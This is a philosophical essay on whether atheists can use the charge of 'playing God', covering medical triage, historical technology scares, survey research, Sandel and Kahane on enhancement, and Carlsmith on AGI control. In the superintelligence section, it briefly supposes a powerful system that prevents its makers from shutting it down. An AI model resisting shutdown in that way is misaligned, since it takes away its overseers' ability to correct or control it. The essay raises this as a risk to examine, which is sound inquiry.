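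In an old Jewish retelling, the builders took no notice when a man fell from the tower, but when a brick fell, they sat down and wept. Their fault in this version is treating people as less important than the project, which anyone can condemn. Anyone can also accept Leo's attack on domination, but an atheist can accept only part of his attack on self-sufficiency. An atheist can agree that it is bad to think one needs no correction from other people, but he can't fault humanity for managing without God, because he thinks it has always had to.

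### One ventilator

A doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will probably die without it. Suppose the first has a 60% chance of surviving with the ventilator and the second a 30% chance, and each has a 5% chance without it. If she gives it to the first patient, the expected number of survivors is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. If she gives it to the second, it is 0.35. If she tosses a coin, it is 0.50, and if she uses it for neither, it is 0.10.

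The complaint of ignorance is partly fair here, because the percentages are estimates and she could be wrong about either patient. But she doesn't need God's knowledge to do better than picking at random. The complaint would be fair if she treated a 30% chance as no chance, or if she thought she could tell whose life was worth more. The complaint about lack of control hardly applies, because although she can't control the disease, she can switch the ventilator off or move it.

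Her authority depends on how she came to make the decision. If her hospital has a published rule for these cases and she follows it, she is doing her job. If she gives the machine to the patient she likes better, she has made a decision that nobody authorized her to make, and the other patient's family could reasonably say she was playing God, even if they weren't religious.

The remaining meaning is trespass, the idea that only God should choose who lives. But the doctor can't avoid choosing. If she refuses to touch the ventilator, both patients will probably die because of her refusal. Tossing a coin or treating whoever arrived first is also a choice, since she could have used another rule. A believer might prefer the coin as a way of leaving the matter to God, and people in the Bible cast lots for roughly that reason. But a human being still decides to toss it, and in this example that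 means 0.15 fewer expected survivors.

This objection applies well beyond hospitals. In Nautilus' *The Philosopher Who Says We Should Play God*, the philosopher says that "We're playing god every day" and that it makes no moral difference whether nature or a person caused something. John Harris, a British bioethicist whom Kirkham discusses, argues that nobody who vaccinates her children can believe it is wrong to disturb the natural order. Kirkham replies that a parent can believe both that nature mostly does a good job and that protecting children is part of a human being's proper role. Harris has shown only that some interference with nature is acceptable, which few people ever denied.

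If everybody plays God every day, as the Nautilus philosopher claims, then saying that someone is playing God neither condemns nor excuses them, and the doctor still has to explain why she chose this patient.

### Training a superintelligence

Suppose a company is about to train a system that it expects to be a superintelligence. The complaint of ignorance is much stronger here than it was in the hospital. Doctors base their estimates on experience with many patients with failing lungs. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there is no record from which to estimate what one would do, and Chadwick's point about actions that exceed all previous powers applies almost word for word. The company might learn a good deal from testing smaller systems, but it would have to assume that the larger system would behave like them.

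The three religious leaders' worry about organisms that nobody can recall applies too. The company could keep its system on its own machines and be ready to shut it down, which nobody can do with a bacterium in the sea. But if the system is as capable as the company hopes, it may be able to stop the company from doing either. A developer who claims to be in control should be able to say what he would do in that case and how he knows it would work.

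A doctor has authority because patients come to the hospital for treatment and the hospital appoints the doctor, but most of the people a superintelligence would affect have never dealt with the company building it. Whether a government's permission would give the company enough authority is a separate and large question.

Some people will also feel that only God should make a mind greater than our own. The scholars who advised the President's Commission would probably have asked what the mind was for. On Leo's account, too, the charge seems to depend on whether the makers want to serve other people or rule them.

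The company can use the doctor's defence. AI might find cures for diseases that kill millions, and if the company doesn't build it, some people will die who would have lived. The President's Commission similarly said of gene splicing that turning away from a possible cure would itself raise serious ethical problems. So neither the company nor its critics can claim that doing nothing would be neutral.

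But the company's position differs from the doctor's in ways that weaken the defence. If the doctor does nothing, two particular people will very probably die tonight. If the company does nothing, the world loses some benefits and perhaps avoids some harms, and nobody can estimate either well. The company could also wait a year and consult people, which the doctor has no time to do. If it waits, it can still go ahead later, but once it goes ahead it may be unable to reverse the decision. The company might answer that a less careful rival would build the system in the meantime. That is a serious argument if true, but it would need evidence about the rivals.

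### What is left for an unbeliever

Most people who say "playing God" could make a stronger case by saying "you don't know enough", "you can't control this" or "nobody gave you the right", because the accused would then have a specific claim to answer. Ball advises asking them what they mean, and most of the time they would give one of these replies.

Coady's version adds to the three plain complaints the charge that a developer knows he knows too little and still acts as though he could not be mistaken, for instance by taking steps he can't reverse and refusing to let anyone overrule him. The ignorance alone may not be his fault. Acting this way is probably a kind of arrogance, though a man can do it while being modest about his talents and polite to everyone. De Castro and Alvarez's *Playing God* quotes the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey, who wrote in 1970 that "as we learn to be men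 we will not want to play God", which even an atheist could accept as advice about growing up.

Strict trespass is a real objection, distinct from the others, but it assumes that God has kept something for himself and that we can find out what. The dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro* is a problem for this objection even among believers, who can ask whether God forbids a thing because it is wrong or whether it is wrong because God forbids it. If God forbids it because it is wrong, there must be a reason it is wrong, and the believer can give that reason to an unbeliever. If it is wrong only because God forbids it, the unbeliever has no reason to accept the objection.

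An atheist might try to keep the objection by saying that the role of God is vacant and should stay vacant. They would be right that nobody should have unlimited power over everyone else, but that is an objection to power over people, so it belongs with the complaint about authority. It would not count against a superintelligence that everyone had freely agreed to build, that its makers understood, and that anyone could switch off. A believer could still compare that project to Babel, but an atheist who was still uneasy about it would have to say what people stood to lose.

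## Whether the accusation picks out dangerous technologies

An atheist who feels uneasy about a new technology might trust the feeling without being able to explain it. If past accusations of hubris were often right, a new one is worth heeding, just as a smoke alarm is worth heeding even if you don't know how it works. But an alarm is useful only if it goes off more often when there is a fire. For the accusation to be useful in the same way, people must have made it more often about dangerous technologies than about safe ones.

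This test is fair to anyone who means the accusation as a warning, but not to every accuser. A believer who thinks God has reserved a task for himself isn't predicting an accident, so a good safety record doesn't answer his objection.

### Five famous cases

Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod, which he proposed around 1750, carries lightning from a roof harmlessly into the ground. In about 1758, the future US president John Adams wrote in his diary that he had heard people "of the highest Rank" call the rod an impious attempt to rob the Almighty of his thunder.

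The best-known critic of lightning rods is Thomas Prince, pastor of the Old South Church in Boston, who suggested after an earthquake in 1755 that rods might make earthquakes worse by drawing electricity from the air into the earth. Boston had more rods than anywhere else in New England, and it seemed to have shaken more. The National Humanities Center's *Two Boston Puritans on God, Earthquakes, Electricity, and Faith* reprints his argument and the reply of John Winthrop, a Harvard professor. Winthrop answered within weeks that Boston had more brick houses and that earthquakes damage brick more than wood, and Prince's prediction turned out to be wrong.

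Andrew Dickson White's *Warfare of Science with Theology*, an influential nineteenth-century history, cites Prince as an opponent of lightning rods. But in January 1756 Prince told the Boston Gazette that he had never been against rods, provided that people trusted in God and not in the rods. White also writes that a Boston physician called Arbuthnot railed against the "presumption" of putting them up. In Adams's diary, as the Massachusetts Historical Society prints it, the man who railed seems to have been Ben Veasey, who was drunk. Arbuthnot is a wit whom Adams praises for his good nature just before that.

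The Church as a whole was not hostile to lightning rods either, and Pope Benedict XIV supported them. The blogger Bede (2005) quotes the historian Cohen, who found that people were slow to adopt rods because they doubted that rods worked, not because of any ban or dogma. The rods saved many lives, so the people of the highest rank had raised a false alarm, though a smaller one than White suggests.

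Anaesthesia in childbirth, which the Edinburgh doctor James Young Simpson introduced in 1847, may not belong on the list. Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, calls the religious opposition to it a myth. He found that opponents mostly thought pain was useful, either for survival or for diagnosis, and that they gave up within fifteen years. The usual story is that believers were outraged because God had told Eve she would bear children in sorrow. Cohen (1996), in *Doctor James Young Simpson, Rabbi Abraham De Sola*, repeats it, writing of a "religious furor". (This Cohen is a surgeon, not the historian of lightning rods.) Simpson did publish a pamphlet in December 1847 answering religious objections, and later historians seem to have taken it as proof that believers had attacked the practice.

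Farr may overstate his case. Doctors at Edinburgh's maternity hospital gave anaesthesia markedly more often in the eleven months after the pamphlet than in the eleven months before, which suggests that it overcame some reluctance. But chloroform had arrived about six weeks before the pamphlet and could explain the rise. In 1849 the editors of a Canadian medical journal asked Rabbi Abraham De Sola what the verse in Genesis meant, so some doctors must have been wondering. He answered that it meant toil, not pain. Still, none of this comes close to a furor. If Farr is mostly right, people should stop citing anaesthesia as a false alarm, and the accusation's record improves slightly.

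Doctors who asked Simpson for evidence that chloroform was safe had a stronger objection than critics who cited Genesis. According to *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia*, Simpson's first paper on chloroform described only six patients. The danger was also real. In January 1848 a fifteen-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died under chloroform while a surgeon was removing her toenail.

People certainly made the accusation against in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. A 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". After the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in July 1978, many critics attacked the procedure as unnatural or as usurping God's prerogatives, according to *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*. Some doctors also doubted that it could produce a normal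 baby.

Most of the public was less worried. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* reports that Gallup interviewed 2,684 Americans in early August 1978 and found 60% in favour of IVF and 28% against, with 53% willing to use it themselves. It is hard to say how far opinion had moved since 1969, because thinking something is against God's will isn't quite the same as opposing it, and Gallup's question mentioned that IVF could give childless couples a child. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* says that people are now rewriting the history, and that the first reaction was largely joy. The centre campaigns against designer babies, so it has a reason not to want IVF remembered as a false alarm, but Gallup's figures support its account. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reports that a US government panel of doctors, scientists and ethicists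 found the research ethically acceptable that year.

More than a million IVF babies had been born by 2003. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In a 2024 Gallup poll reported by Beliefnet, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% morally wrong. The fear of abnormal babies was mostly mistaken, although clinics that implanted several embryos at once caused many risky twin and triplet pregnancies. But Thomas Kelly, speaking for the US Catholic bishops in 1978, had said only that scientists' ability to alter the process of reproduction gave them no moral right to do so. He made no prediction, so the births of healthy children could not disprove his objection.

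People had worried about recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, for several years before three American religious leaders wrote about it in 1980. *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* traces the complaint about playing God to the 1970s. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned in 1976 that nobody can call back a new form of life. Critics feared that an engineered microbe would escape and spread disease. No such epidemic followed, and since 1982 people with diabetes have injected insulin made by engineered bacteria.

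Biologists had voluntarily paused some of the experiments in 1974, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at a meeting at Asilomar in California. Those rules may have prevented an accident, in which case the warning was right and looks like a false alarm because people acted on it. But the authorities later relaxed most of the rules and the epidemics still didn't come, so the danger was probably smaller than people feared.

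The most recent case is that of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them less likely to catch HIV. According to Orbiter's *Halting Progress or Being Moral?*, ABC News asked in a headline whether this was scientific advancement or playing God. The British group Human Genetics Alert, which describes such editing as playing God, compares its potential for disaster to that of climate change.

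Nobody can yet say whether He Jiankui's critics were right. The girls whose embryos he edited are still children, and no independent doctor has published an account of their health. His conduct was wrong for much plainer reasons. He evaded oversight and exposed healthy embryos to an untested procedure when doctors already had safer ways to prevent HIV infection. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

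### Leaded petrol and CFCs

The accusation is a useful warning only if people also make it against technologies that are dangerous. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped car engines from knocking. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924. Public-health experts objected that the compound was poisonous, not that its makers were presumptuous. The appeal to God came from an oil executive, who told a government conference in 1925 that leaded petrol was an apparent "gift of God". Its exhaust damaged children's brains for decades. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

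A few years later Midgley helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. The older refrigerants were toxic or flammable, so CFCs seemed a sensible safety measure, and hardly anyone thinks of refrigeration as playing God. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

People still tend not to see such cases as playing God. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) reports a pilot survey in which Americans saw emitting carbon monoxide while driving as tampering with nature but not as playing God. They did think airline bosses were playing God when they conspired to fix prices.

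The accusation has sometimes picked out dangerous technologies. Dworkin noted that people talked of playing God when scientists split the atom, and nuclear weapons are dangerous. But a handful of famous cases cannot give a success rate, because people repeat the funniest false alarms and those become the most famous. A proper test would take several hundred technologies and have someone who didn't know how each turned out record what critics said at the start. Until somebody does that, it is reasonable to think that the accusation is only loosely connected with danger.

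### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 10% of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that critics accuse the makers of hubris in 9 out of 10 dangerous cases and 8 out of 10 safe ones. All three figures are invented, and the 9 in 10 is generous, given Midgley's career.

Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous and critics make the accusation against 90 of them. The other 900 are safe, and critics make it against 720 of those. So of the 810 technologies that meet the accusation, 90 are dangerous:

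$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{accusation}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.81} \approx 11\%.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and critics accuse 90 of the dangerous ones and 720 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that an accused technology is dangerous is then 90 out of 810, or 11%, compared with 10% before the accusation. The accusation provides almost no information because critics make it about nearly every technology. If they accused only 2 in 10 safe technologies, the chance would be 90 out of 270, or 33%, and the accusation would be worth taking seriously. If they accused 8 in 10 safe technologies but only 5 in 10 dangerous ones, the chance would be 50 out of 770, or about 6%, and the accusation would be mildly reassuring.

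Frequent false alarms are defensible if checking is easy, which is why people put up with smoke detectors that go off over toast. But in the first version of the example, someone who investigates only when critics cry hubris will investigate 810 of the 1,000 technologies and still miss ten dangerous ones, so they might as well investigate all 1,000.

### What makes people say it

If the accusation follows danger only loosely, something else must prompt it. Waytz and Young looked for this in seven studies of Americans whom they recruited online. In one, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable each procedure was. The correlation was −0.50, so the procedures that the first group saw as playing God were ones that the second group tended to condemn. In another study, 365 people gave both ratings for four practices.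 The correlations were −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for military drones and only −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate. Calling something playing God therefore went with condemning it much more closely for vaccines, which save lives, than for burning fossil fuels. (These figures don't say how many people condemned either.)

In the most telling experiment, 494 people compared an established scientific procedure that had known risks with a new one that reduced those risks. They rated the new, safer procedure higher on playing God (3.36 versus 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and lower on moral acceptability (5.08 versus 5.26). The effects were modest ($d$ = 0.42 and 0.32, where $d$ is a standard measure of the size of a difference), but if the accusation were a warning of danger, the riskier procedure should have scored higher on playing God.

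A participant could defend the answer by saying that a new procedure may have undiscovered risks, and that the people who promise it is safer may be wrong. That worry is sensible, and close to Chadwick's reason for taking the charge seriously, but it should apply to any novelty with serious consequences. In a follow-up, 903 people thought a new way of sentencing drug offenders was no more like playing God than the old way, and they found it more acceptable. So novelty seems to prompt the accusation mainly in areas where people think something other than humans ought to be in charge.

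That something needn't be God. Religious belief did not explain the results, and *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications* notes that secular critics of synthetic biology are more likely than theologians to use the phrase "playing God".

It is less certain whether aversion to playing God causes moral disapproval or follows from it. In the last study, people who first described a time when they or someone else had played God then rated scientific procedures as slightly more acceptable than people who had described making a meal ($d$ = 0.20, $n$ = 743). Waytz and Young take this to support their view that the aversion affects moral judgement, but they concede that people may condemn something first and then use the phrase to justify their judgement.

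Research on "tampering with nature" has found something similar, although psychologists have not agreed on a definition and often treat the phrase as a synonym for "unnatural". Raimi, Wolske and colleagues (2020), in *The Aversion to Tampering with Nature (ATN) Scale*, devised a short questionnaire to measure this discomfort, which they say leads some people to see altering nature as "dangerous or hubristic". *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* found, in two large surveys about nuclear waste and nuclear accidents, that a sense of tampering was an important predictor of how risky people thought the technology was. For waste, it predicted this much better than psychologists' standard measures. These surveys measured perceived risk rather than actual harm, and they suggest that a critic who says a technology tampers with nature and is also dangerous may be making the same complaint twice.

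People seem to judge whether a use of AI is unnatural separately from whether it is risky. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate twelve of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variation in the items' average acceptability, and adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised this to 91.4%. Unnaturalness had a correlation of only 0.18 with risk, and items rated more unnatural were less acceptable in every area studied, even after allowing for risk. Of the people who rated a romance with an AI robot, 97% called it unnatural, whereas 62% said this of letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The same people rated both these qualities and acceptability, which probably inflates the match, and when the researchers corrected for this, the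 share of variation explained fell to 46.6%. The study also asked only about using or treating AI, so it provides little evidence of how people judge those who build it.

Little research directly connects playing God with AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) surveyed 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans and found that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. It suggests that moral feelings about interfering with nature may be part of the reason. Since all the Americans were religious, the study can't show whether unbelievers feel the same aversion. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most people did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would oppose it even if it proved beneficial.

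Even if the accusers are only reacting to novelty, they may still be right, because true beliefs have psychological causes too. A man who was bitten as a child and now fears all dogs may be right about a particular dog, and the way to find out is to look at the dog. But his history gives other people a reason not to treat his fear as evidence, because he would fear a gentle dog too. Similarly, the psychology can explain why people make the accusation against 8 in 10 safe technologies, but it doesn't show whether AI is one of the safe ones. Developers also have psychological reasons for their confidence, such as money and pride in their work, and those don't prove that AI is dangerous.

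People who would oppose AI even if it proved beneficial may be acting on principle rather than out of stubbornness, just as an opponent of slavery would not have changed his mind on learning that it was profitable. But because their opposition does not depend on AI being harmful, nobody should count it as a forecast of harm.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Defenders of the accusation have a good reply: these technologies turned out well partly because people could recover from most of their mistakes. Doctors learned to give chloroform more carefully after patients died. IVF failed many times before Louise Brown was born. Even with CFCs, governments had time to agree on limits in 1987 and on a complete phase-out in 1990, and the ozone layer is slowly healing. This record is a poor guide to a technology whose first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

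The record of warnings that came true also cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. We would therefore find no such cases in our past however dangerous technology was.

This reply applies to superintelligence if its makers could not shut it down or repair what it did, but not to everything an AI company does. OpenAI, for example, took only days to withdraw a version of its chatbot that flattered users.

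But the reply supports caution, which is not the same as supporting the charge of hubris. Let $p$ be the probability of disaster, $L$ the loss if it happens, and $K$ the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, such as waiting for more tests. If only expected harm matters, the precaution is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{K}{L}.$$

In the invented example, the accusation raised $p$ from 10% to 11%. If the loss is a thousand times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 0.1%, so the precaution was already worth taking before the accusation. The threshold rises to 20% if the loss is only five times the cost, and the precaution isn't worth taking even afterwards. The accusation changes the decision only when the threshold lies between 10% and 11%. Irreversibility matters a great deal because it makes $L$ enormous, but this is true with or without the accusation.

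The charge might still be useful if people made it especially often about irreversible technologies. Some accusers, such as Chargaff and the three religious leaders, did worry about organisms that nobody can recall. But people also made the charge about lightning rods, which owners can take down, and about IVF, which a clinic can stop offering. They hardly ever made it about CFCs, which stay in the air for decades, or about leaded petrol, whose lead is still in the soil of many cities.

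So the reply replaces the charge of hubris with an argument about risk rather than the developer's character. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that a particular mistake would be permanent and is likely enough to matter, and a developer can dispute either point with evidence.

In his second warning, which White left out, Prince told Bostonians to guard against "a vain and dangerous Security" in their iron rods. He was wrong about earthquakes, and the rods worked, but this warning was about character, and it still applies because people can trust even an effective lightning rod too much.

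## Whether human limits can bind without a god

Michael Sandel, the Harvard philosopher who called human enhancement Promethean, worries about it much as Thomas Prince worried about lightning rods. He thinks something would be wrong with genetic enhancement even if it were safe, fair and freely chosen, and that people without religion can see what the problem is. If he is right, an atheist who feels uneasy about a harmless technology can say what people stand to lose from it.

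### Sandel's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancement as using biomedical means to improve people beyond what health requires. Surgery that counts as treatment for a cyclist's injured ankle would be enhancement if the ankle were healthy and the aim were to win races.

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, starts by setting aside the usual objections. Parents who choose a child's genes don't take away the child's freedom to choose them, because no child has that freedom. Enhanced athletes would have an advantage over others, but some athletes have always had better genes. If only the rich could afford to make their children taller, the government could subsidise everyone else. His cleanest case is a clinic in Virginia that sorted sperm so that couples could choose a baby's sex before conception. This avoided the question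 of discarding embryos, and the clinic accepted only couples who wanted to balance their families, so it was unlikely to leave the country short of girls. Sandel asks whether anything is left to worry about, and his answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Our talents and powers are not wholly our own doing, and not everything in the world is there for us to use as we like. He calls this the "giftedness" of life.
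2. It is good for people to appreciate this. Parenthood teaches it better than anything else, because parents love children whose qualities they could not choose. Sandel borrows a phrase from the theologian William F. May, "openness to the unbidden", where the unbidden is whatever comes to us without our having chosen or controlled it.
3. Genetic enhancement expresses and encourages a drive to mastery over nature, including human nature.
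4. People in the grip of this drive overlook the gifted character of life, and may lose the ability to appreciate it.
5. So enhancement is objectionable even when it harms nobody.

"The problem lies in the hubris of the designing parents," Michael Sandel writes, and he thinks this hubris would spoil their relation to the child even if they were not tyrants. He objects to their disposition rather than to any particular act. He finds the same disposition in parents who drive their children through tennis camps and exam coaching, so the fault is not specific to genetic design.

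Sandel exempts medicine because healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish. But the distinction between healing and enhancement is hard to maintain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a vaccine can raise a healthy body's resistance above the normal range, and almost everybody considers vaccines good medicine.

Sandel's secular argument is that mastery over their own traits would leave people with less humility, too much responsibility, and less solidarity. A coach who can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place may one day blame him for being too short. Sandel compares solidarity to insurance, whose cost the healthy and the sick share because nobody knows who will fall ill. If genetic tests could predict this, the healthy would leave and everyone else's premiums would soar. Similarly, he thinks successful people share their wealth more willingly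 when they see their talents as luck.

But a woman whose parents paid for her mathematical ability has done no more to earn it than a woman who got hers by chance, and she knows she owes it to her parents. Sandel's forecast could still come true, since people who inherit money often think they deserve it. Enhanced people who thought the same about their talents would be mistaken, because being enhanced would not make those talents their own achievement.

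### Kahane's reply

In *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane calls something absolutely unbidden only if nobody chose it. A speaker's last-minute cancellation is unbidden for the organisers, but not absolutely, because the speaker chose it. Kahane argues that if God exists, nothing is absolutely unbidden. The Moravian Church once drew lots to decide whether some couples should marry, but its members believed that the lots expressed God's will, so they were trusting God rather than chance. Only an atheist who draws lots is really leaving the matter to chance. Kahane concludes that unbelievers should presume in favour of mastery, because if something matters and you can permissibly make it go better, it is odd not to try.

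Sandel ends his essay by warning that mastery may leave us with "nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will". Kahane thinks this confuses mastery with wilfulness, the refusal to accept any limit on what one wants. Milton's Satan is wilful, because he knows what is good and rejects it. But people can master only what lies outside their wills, and in trying they usually learn how hard it is to control. Parents who use IVF to select an embryo face an unpleasant procedure that may fail. They also follow a standard they did not invent, since they want the child to have a good life. Kahane says that parents who merely wanted to assert themselves would presumably pick traits at random, as happens in nature.

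Next he argues that humility toward the world makes sense only if the world has ranks. Human beings could overstep a station that God had assigned them, but without God there is nobody above them to offend, and the universe will not punish them for aiming too high. An appeal to what is natural does no better, because natural selection favours reproduction, not goodness. And if we could learn from nature how to live, we could follow that guidance and would not need the idea of the unbidden. Kahane also quotes a remark from Sandel's later book, that we may have to choose between shaking off our unease and finding a way to "the re-enchantment of nature". This suggests that Sandel doubts whether his argument works without some enchantment.

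A person who bans enhancement to protect the unbidden, meaning what we don't choose or control, is himself trying to master technology, other people's choices and the future. Kahane suspects that such a person fears losing control and wants only the kinds of chance he is used to. Nobody proposes making us more open to the unbidden by assigning spouses by lottery, or by making contraception compulsory but randomly faulty.

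Sandel's defenders can resist the point about wilfulness. Sandel borrows May's distinction between accepting love, which affirms a child as he is, and transforming love, which tries to improve him, and says that each goes wrong without the other. A father who keeps redesigning his son for the son's own good is not wilful in Kahane's sense, but the son could still complain that his father never accepted him as he was.

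They can also deny that humility needs a ranked universe. A rich man who takes credit for his own genes is mistaken whether or not God exists, in much the same way as Aristotle's lucky fool. Sandel would have to give up some of his vocabulary, because a gift needs a giver, and Kahane thinks an atheist who feels literally grateful to the universe has slipped into idolatry. But Sandel could still make most of his point by calling talents "unearned".

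The claim that forbidding is mastery proves less than it seems. A mother who resolves never to read her daughter's diary controls herself and so has less control over her daughter. A law against reading other people's diaries does control people, but it gives lawmakers no say over what anyone writes. Kahane is right, though, that a man who wants to halt a technology can't claim that he doesn't want to control anything.

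Sandel is least convincing when he predicts what enhancement will do to people. Kahane points out that we can learn that our control over the world is limited in many ways besides parenthood, such as through natural science, and that if parenthood were the main way, monks and nuns would have a poor grasp of reality. A couple who chose their daughter's eye colour will still discover by the time she is two that she has a will of her own. Sandel describes a real fault, the inability to leave anything alone, but gives little reason to think that most people who used enhancement would have it.

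### Fear, humility and a human sort of life

Other secular philosophers have tried to find limits that don't depend on the value of chance. In *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) describes "Promethean fear", a fear of taking our relations with nature too lightly rather than a fear of punishment. He compares it to the healthy respect people have for mountains and treacherous seas, which are dangerous and don't care about us.

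A climber with this respect still climbs, but she checks the weather, takes a rope and turns back when she has to. Promethean fear doesn't put any mountain out of bounds, but it does rule out climbing one unprepared, and her friends can judge whether she has it by looking at what she packs. Accusing someone of lacking this fear is therefore better than most accusations, because a person can be innocent of it.

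Without a god, respect for human limits may be only prudence. A climber who was certain she would come to no harm would seem to have nothing left to fear. Williams wants more than prudence, because he thinks we need a sense that some things are not in our power. He also sees that this leads to a paradox much like Kahane's. A wilderness that people have decided to preserve is a kind of park, so they have to use their power to maintain a sense of what lies beyond it. Williams accepts this paradox and still thinks wilderness should be preserved.

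Fear is also an unreliable reason to leave something alone, because people who are afraid of a forest may treat it carefully but may also want to destroy it. Hailwood, an environmental philosopher, reports that Robert Elliot cited Williams to support the view that nature's otherness can't be what makes it valuable, since sensing it might fill people with overwhelming fear.

The American philosopher Thomas Hill opens "Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments" (1983) with a wealthy neighbour who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree, cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. The man owned the land and didn't care for plants. Hill found it hard to say whose rights the man had violated, so he asked instead what sort of person would do such a thing.

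Hill answers that such a person probably lacks proper humility. Someone has proper humility if he can feel that things matter apart from their effect on him and the people he cares about; he need not have a low opinion of himself. A man may know all the astronomy and biology that show how small he is and still treat whatever is no use to him as worthless. Hill thinks that people who learn to value other things for their own sake usually come to value nature too.

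Hill qualifies his claim with "usually". He grants that someone could be humble and still have no feeling for nature, so paving a garden is evidence of a vice but not proof. For the same reason, his account forbids nothing. If the neighbour had loved the tree, agonised for a month, and felled it because its roots were cracking a nursery school next door, the outcome for the tree would be the same, but Hill would have no complaint about his character.

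In his 2024 essay *On green*, the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith struggles to explain why casually cutting down a giant redwood for lumber feels repugnant to him. He considers the obvious explanations, such as the tree's usefulness, other people's love of it, the animals that live in it and the tree's own rights, and finds that none matches what he feels when he looks up at it. He admits that the feeling may be confused, since he has it about big, old, impressive trees and not about small ones. His reaction seems to depend largely on the cutting being casual, which is a matter of the logger's attitude.

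Martha Nussbaum's 1990 essay "Transcending Humanity" comes closest to setting an actual limit. She starts with the *Odyssey*, where the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal and ageless if he stays with her. He chooses to go home to his wife, who will grow old and die. Nussbaum thinks he chooses well, because much of what people admire and love depends on their being mortal and needy. Homer's gods cannot be very brave, since they can't be killed, and an athletic contest would be pointless for a being without bodily limits. She describes hubris as failing to understand what sort of life one has and failing to look within that life for what is worth having.

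Pope Leo's encyclical makes a related claim, that people flourish through their limits, but in Nussbaum's account limits matter because of what they make possible, whether or not a god or anyone else imposed them. She still wants people to struggle against death and disease, and to try to be much better than they are, as long as they are trying to live a human life well rather than exchange it for another kind.

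So Nussbaum does rule out wanting to leave the human condition altogether in the belief that this would be a better life *for us*. But it is hard to say which limits belong to the human condition. For most of history parents expected to bury some of their children, and people built much religion and poetry around that. Vaccines and clean water ended that expectation in much of the world, and nobody thinks the survivors are less human. A person who lived for a thousand years might likewise find new things to be brave about. Nussbaum can answer that a thousand years is still a human life of a kind and immortality isn't, but most real proposals are for something in between.

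Carlsmith describes some of what people might lose by going too far. Much of what they enjoy involves something they don't fully control, as in surfing, conversation, or dancing with a partner who leads well. He asks what love would be if you could design the person you loved. He still expects a good future with far greater powers to be much better overall than life now, and he is sceptical of people who argue otherwise. An atheist uneasy about a project that everyone has agreed to can point to these possible losses, but they are a reason to protect certain pleasures rather than to cancel the project.

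### Too much control or too little

Sandel fears that people will control too much, while most people who fear superintelligence worry about controlling too little. As Carlsmith presents their argument, AGI would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than ours, and that is scary. He grants that the logic is not airtight, but says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

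His 2024 essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, considers both fears and argues that one leads to the other. It begins with an outlook that Carlsmith calls deep atheism and associates above all with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. Deep atheists think the world has no underlying goodness, so nature can't be trusted to turn out well. They also think that intelligence won't save us, because clever beings need not come to share the same values. In a lecture summing up the series, Carlsmith gave the example of a chess program, which can keep getting better at chess without ever deciding that it should help the meek.

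Competition can't be trusted either, because a competitor who sacrifices goodness for power gains an edge. If nature, intelligence and competition are all unreliable, a good future seems to depend on somebody with the right values taking charge. Each person's best candidate is himself, since nobody else has exactly his values. Deep atheists often add that small differences in values become enormous when a very powerful agent acts on them. If so, a man should fear a superintelligent version of his own mother almost as much as he fears a hostile AI. Carlsmith says he has not given a tight argument for this last step, and he allows that humans may turn out to agree with each other much more than with AIs.

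The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion and turned the charge of hubris around, writing in an essay that Carlsmith quotes, "I do not have enough hubris not to try to kill God". He used "God" to mean the blind competitive forces that now run the world, and he seems to have thought it arrogant to expect them not to harm us. He wanted to replace them with a "Gardener" that would rule the universe to serve human values, although he knew that setting up such a ruler risks producing a Stalin.

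Alexander's argument also expresses the drive to mastery, but its source is fear. He thinks that everything people love will disappear unless somebody takes control, whereas Sandel's designing parents want to perfect a child who would probably have been fine. Alexander's reasoning applies Kahane's presumption in favour of mastery to the whole universe.

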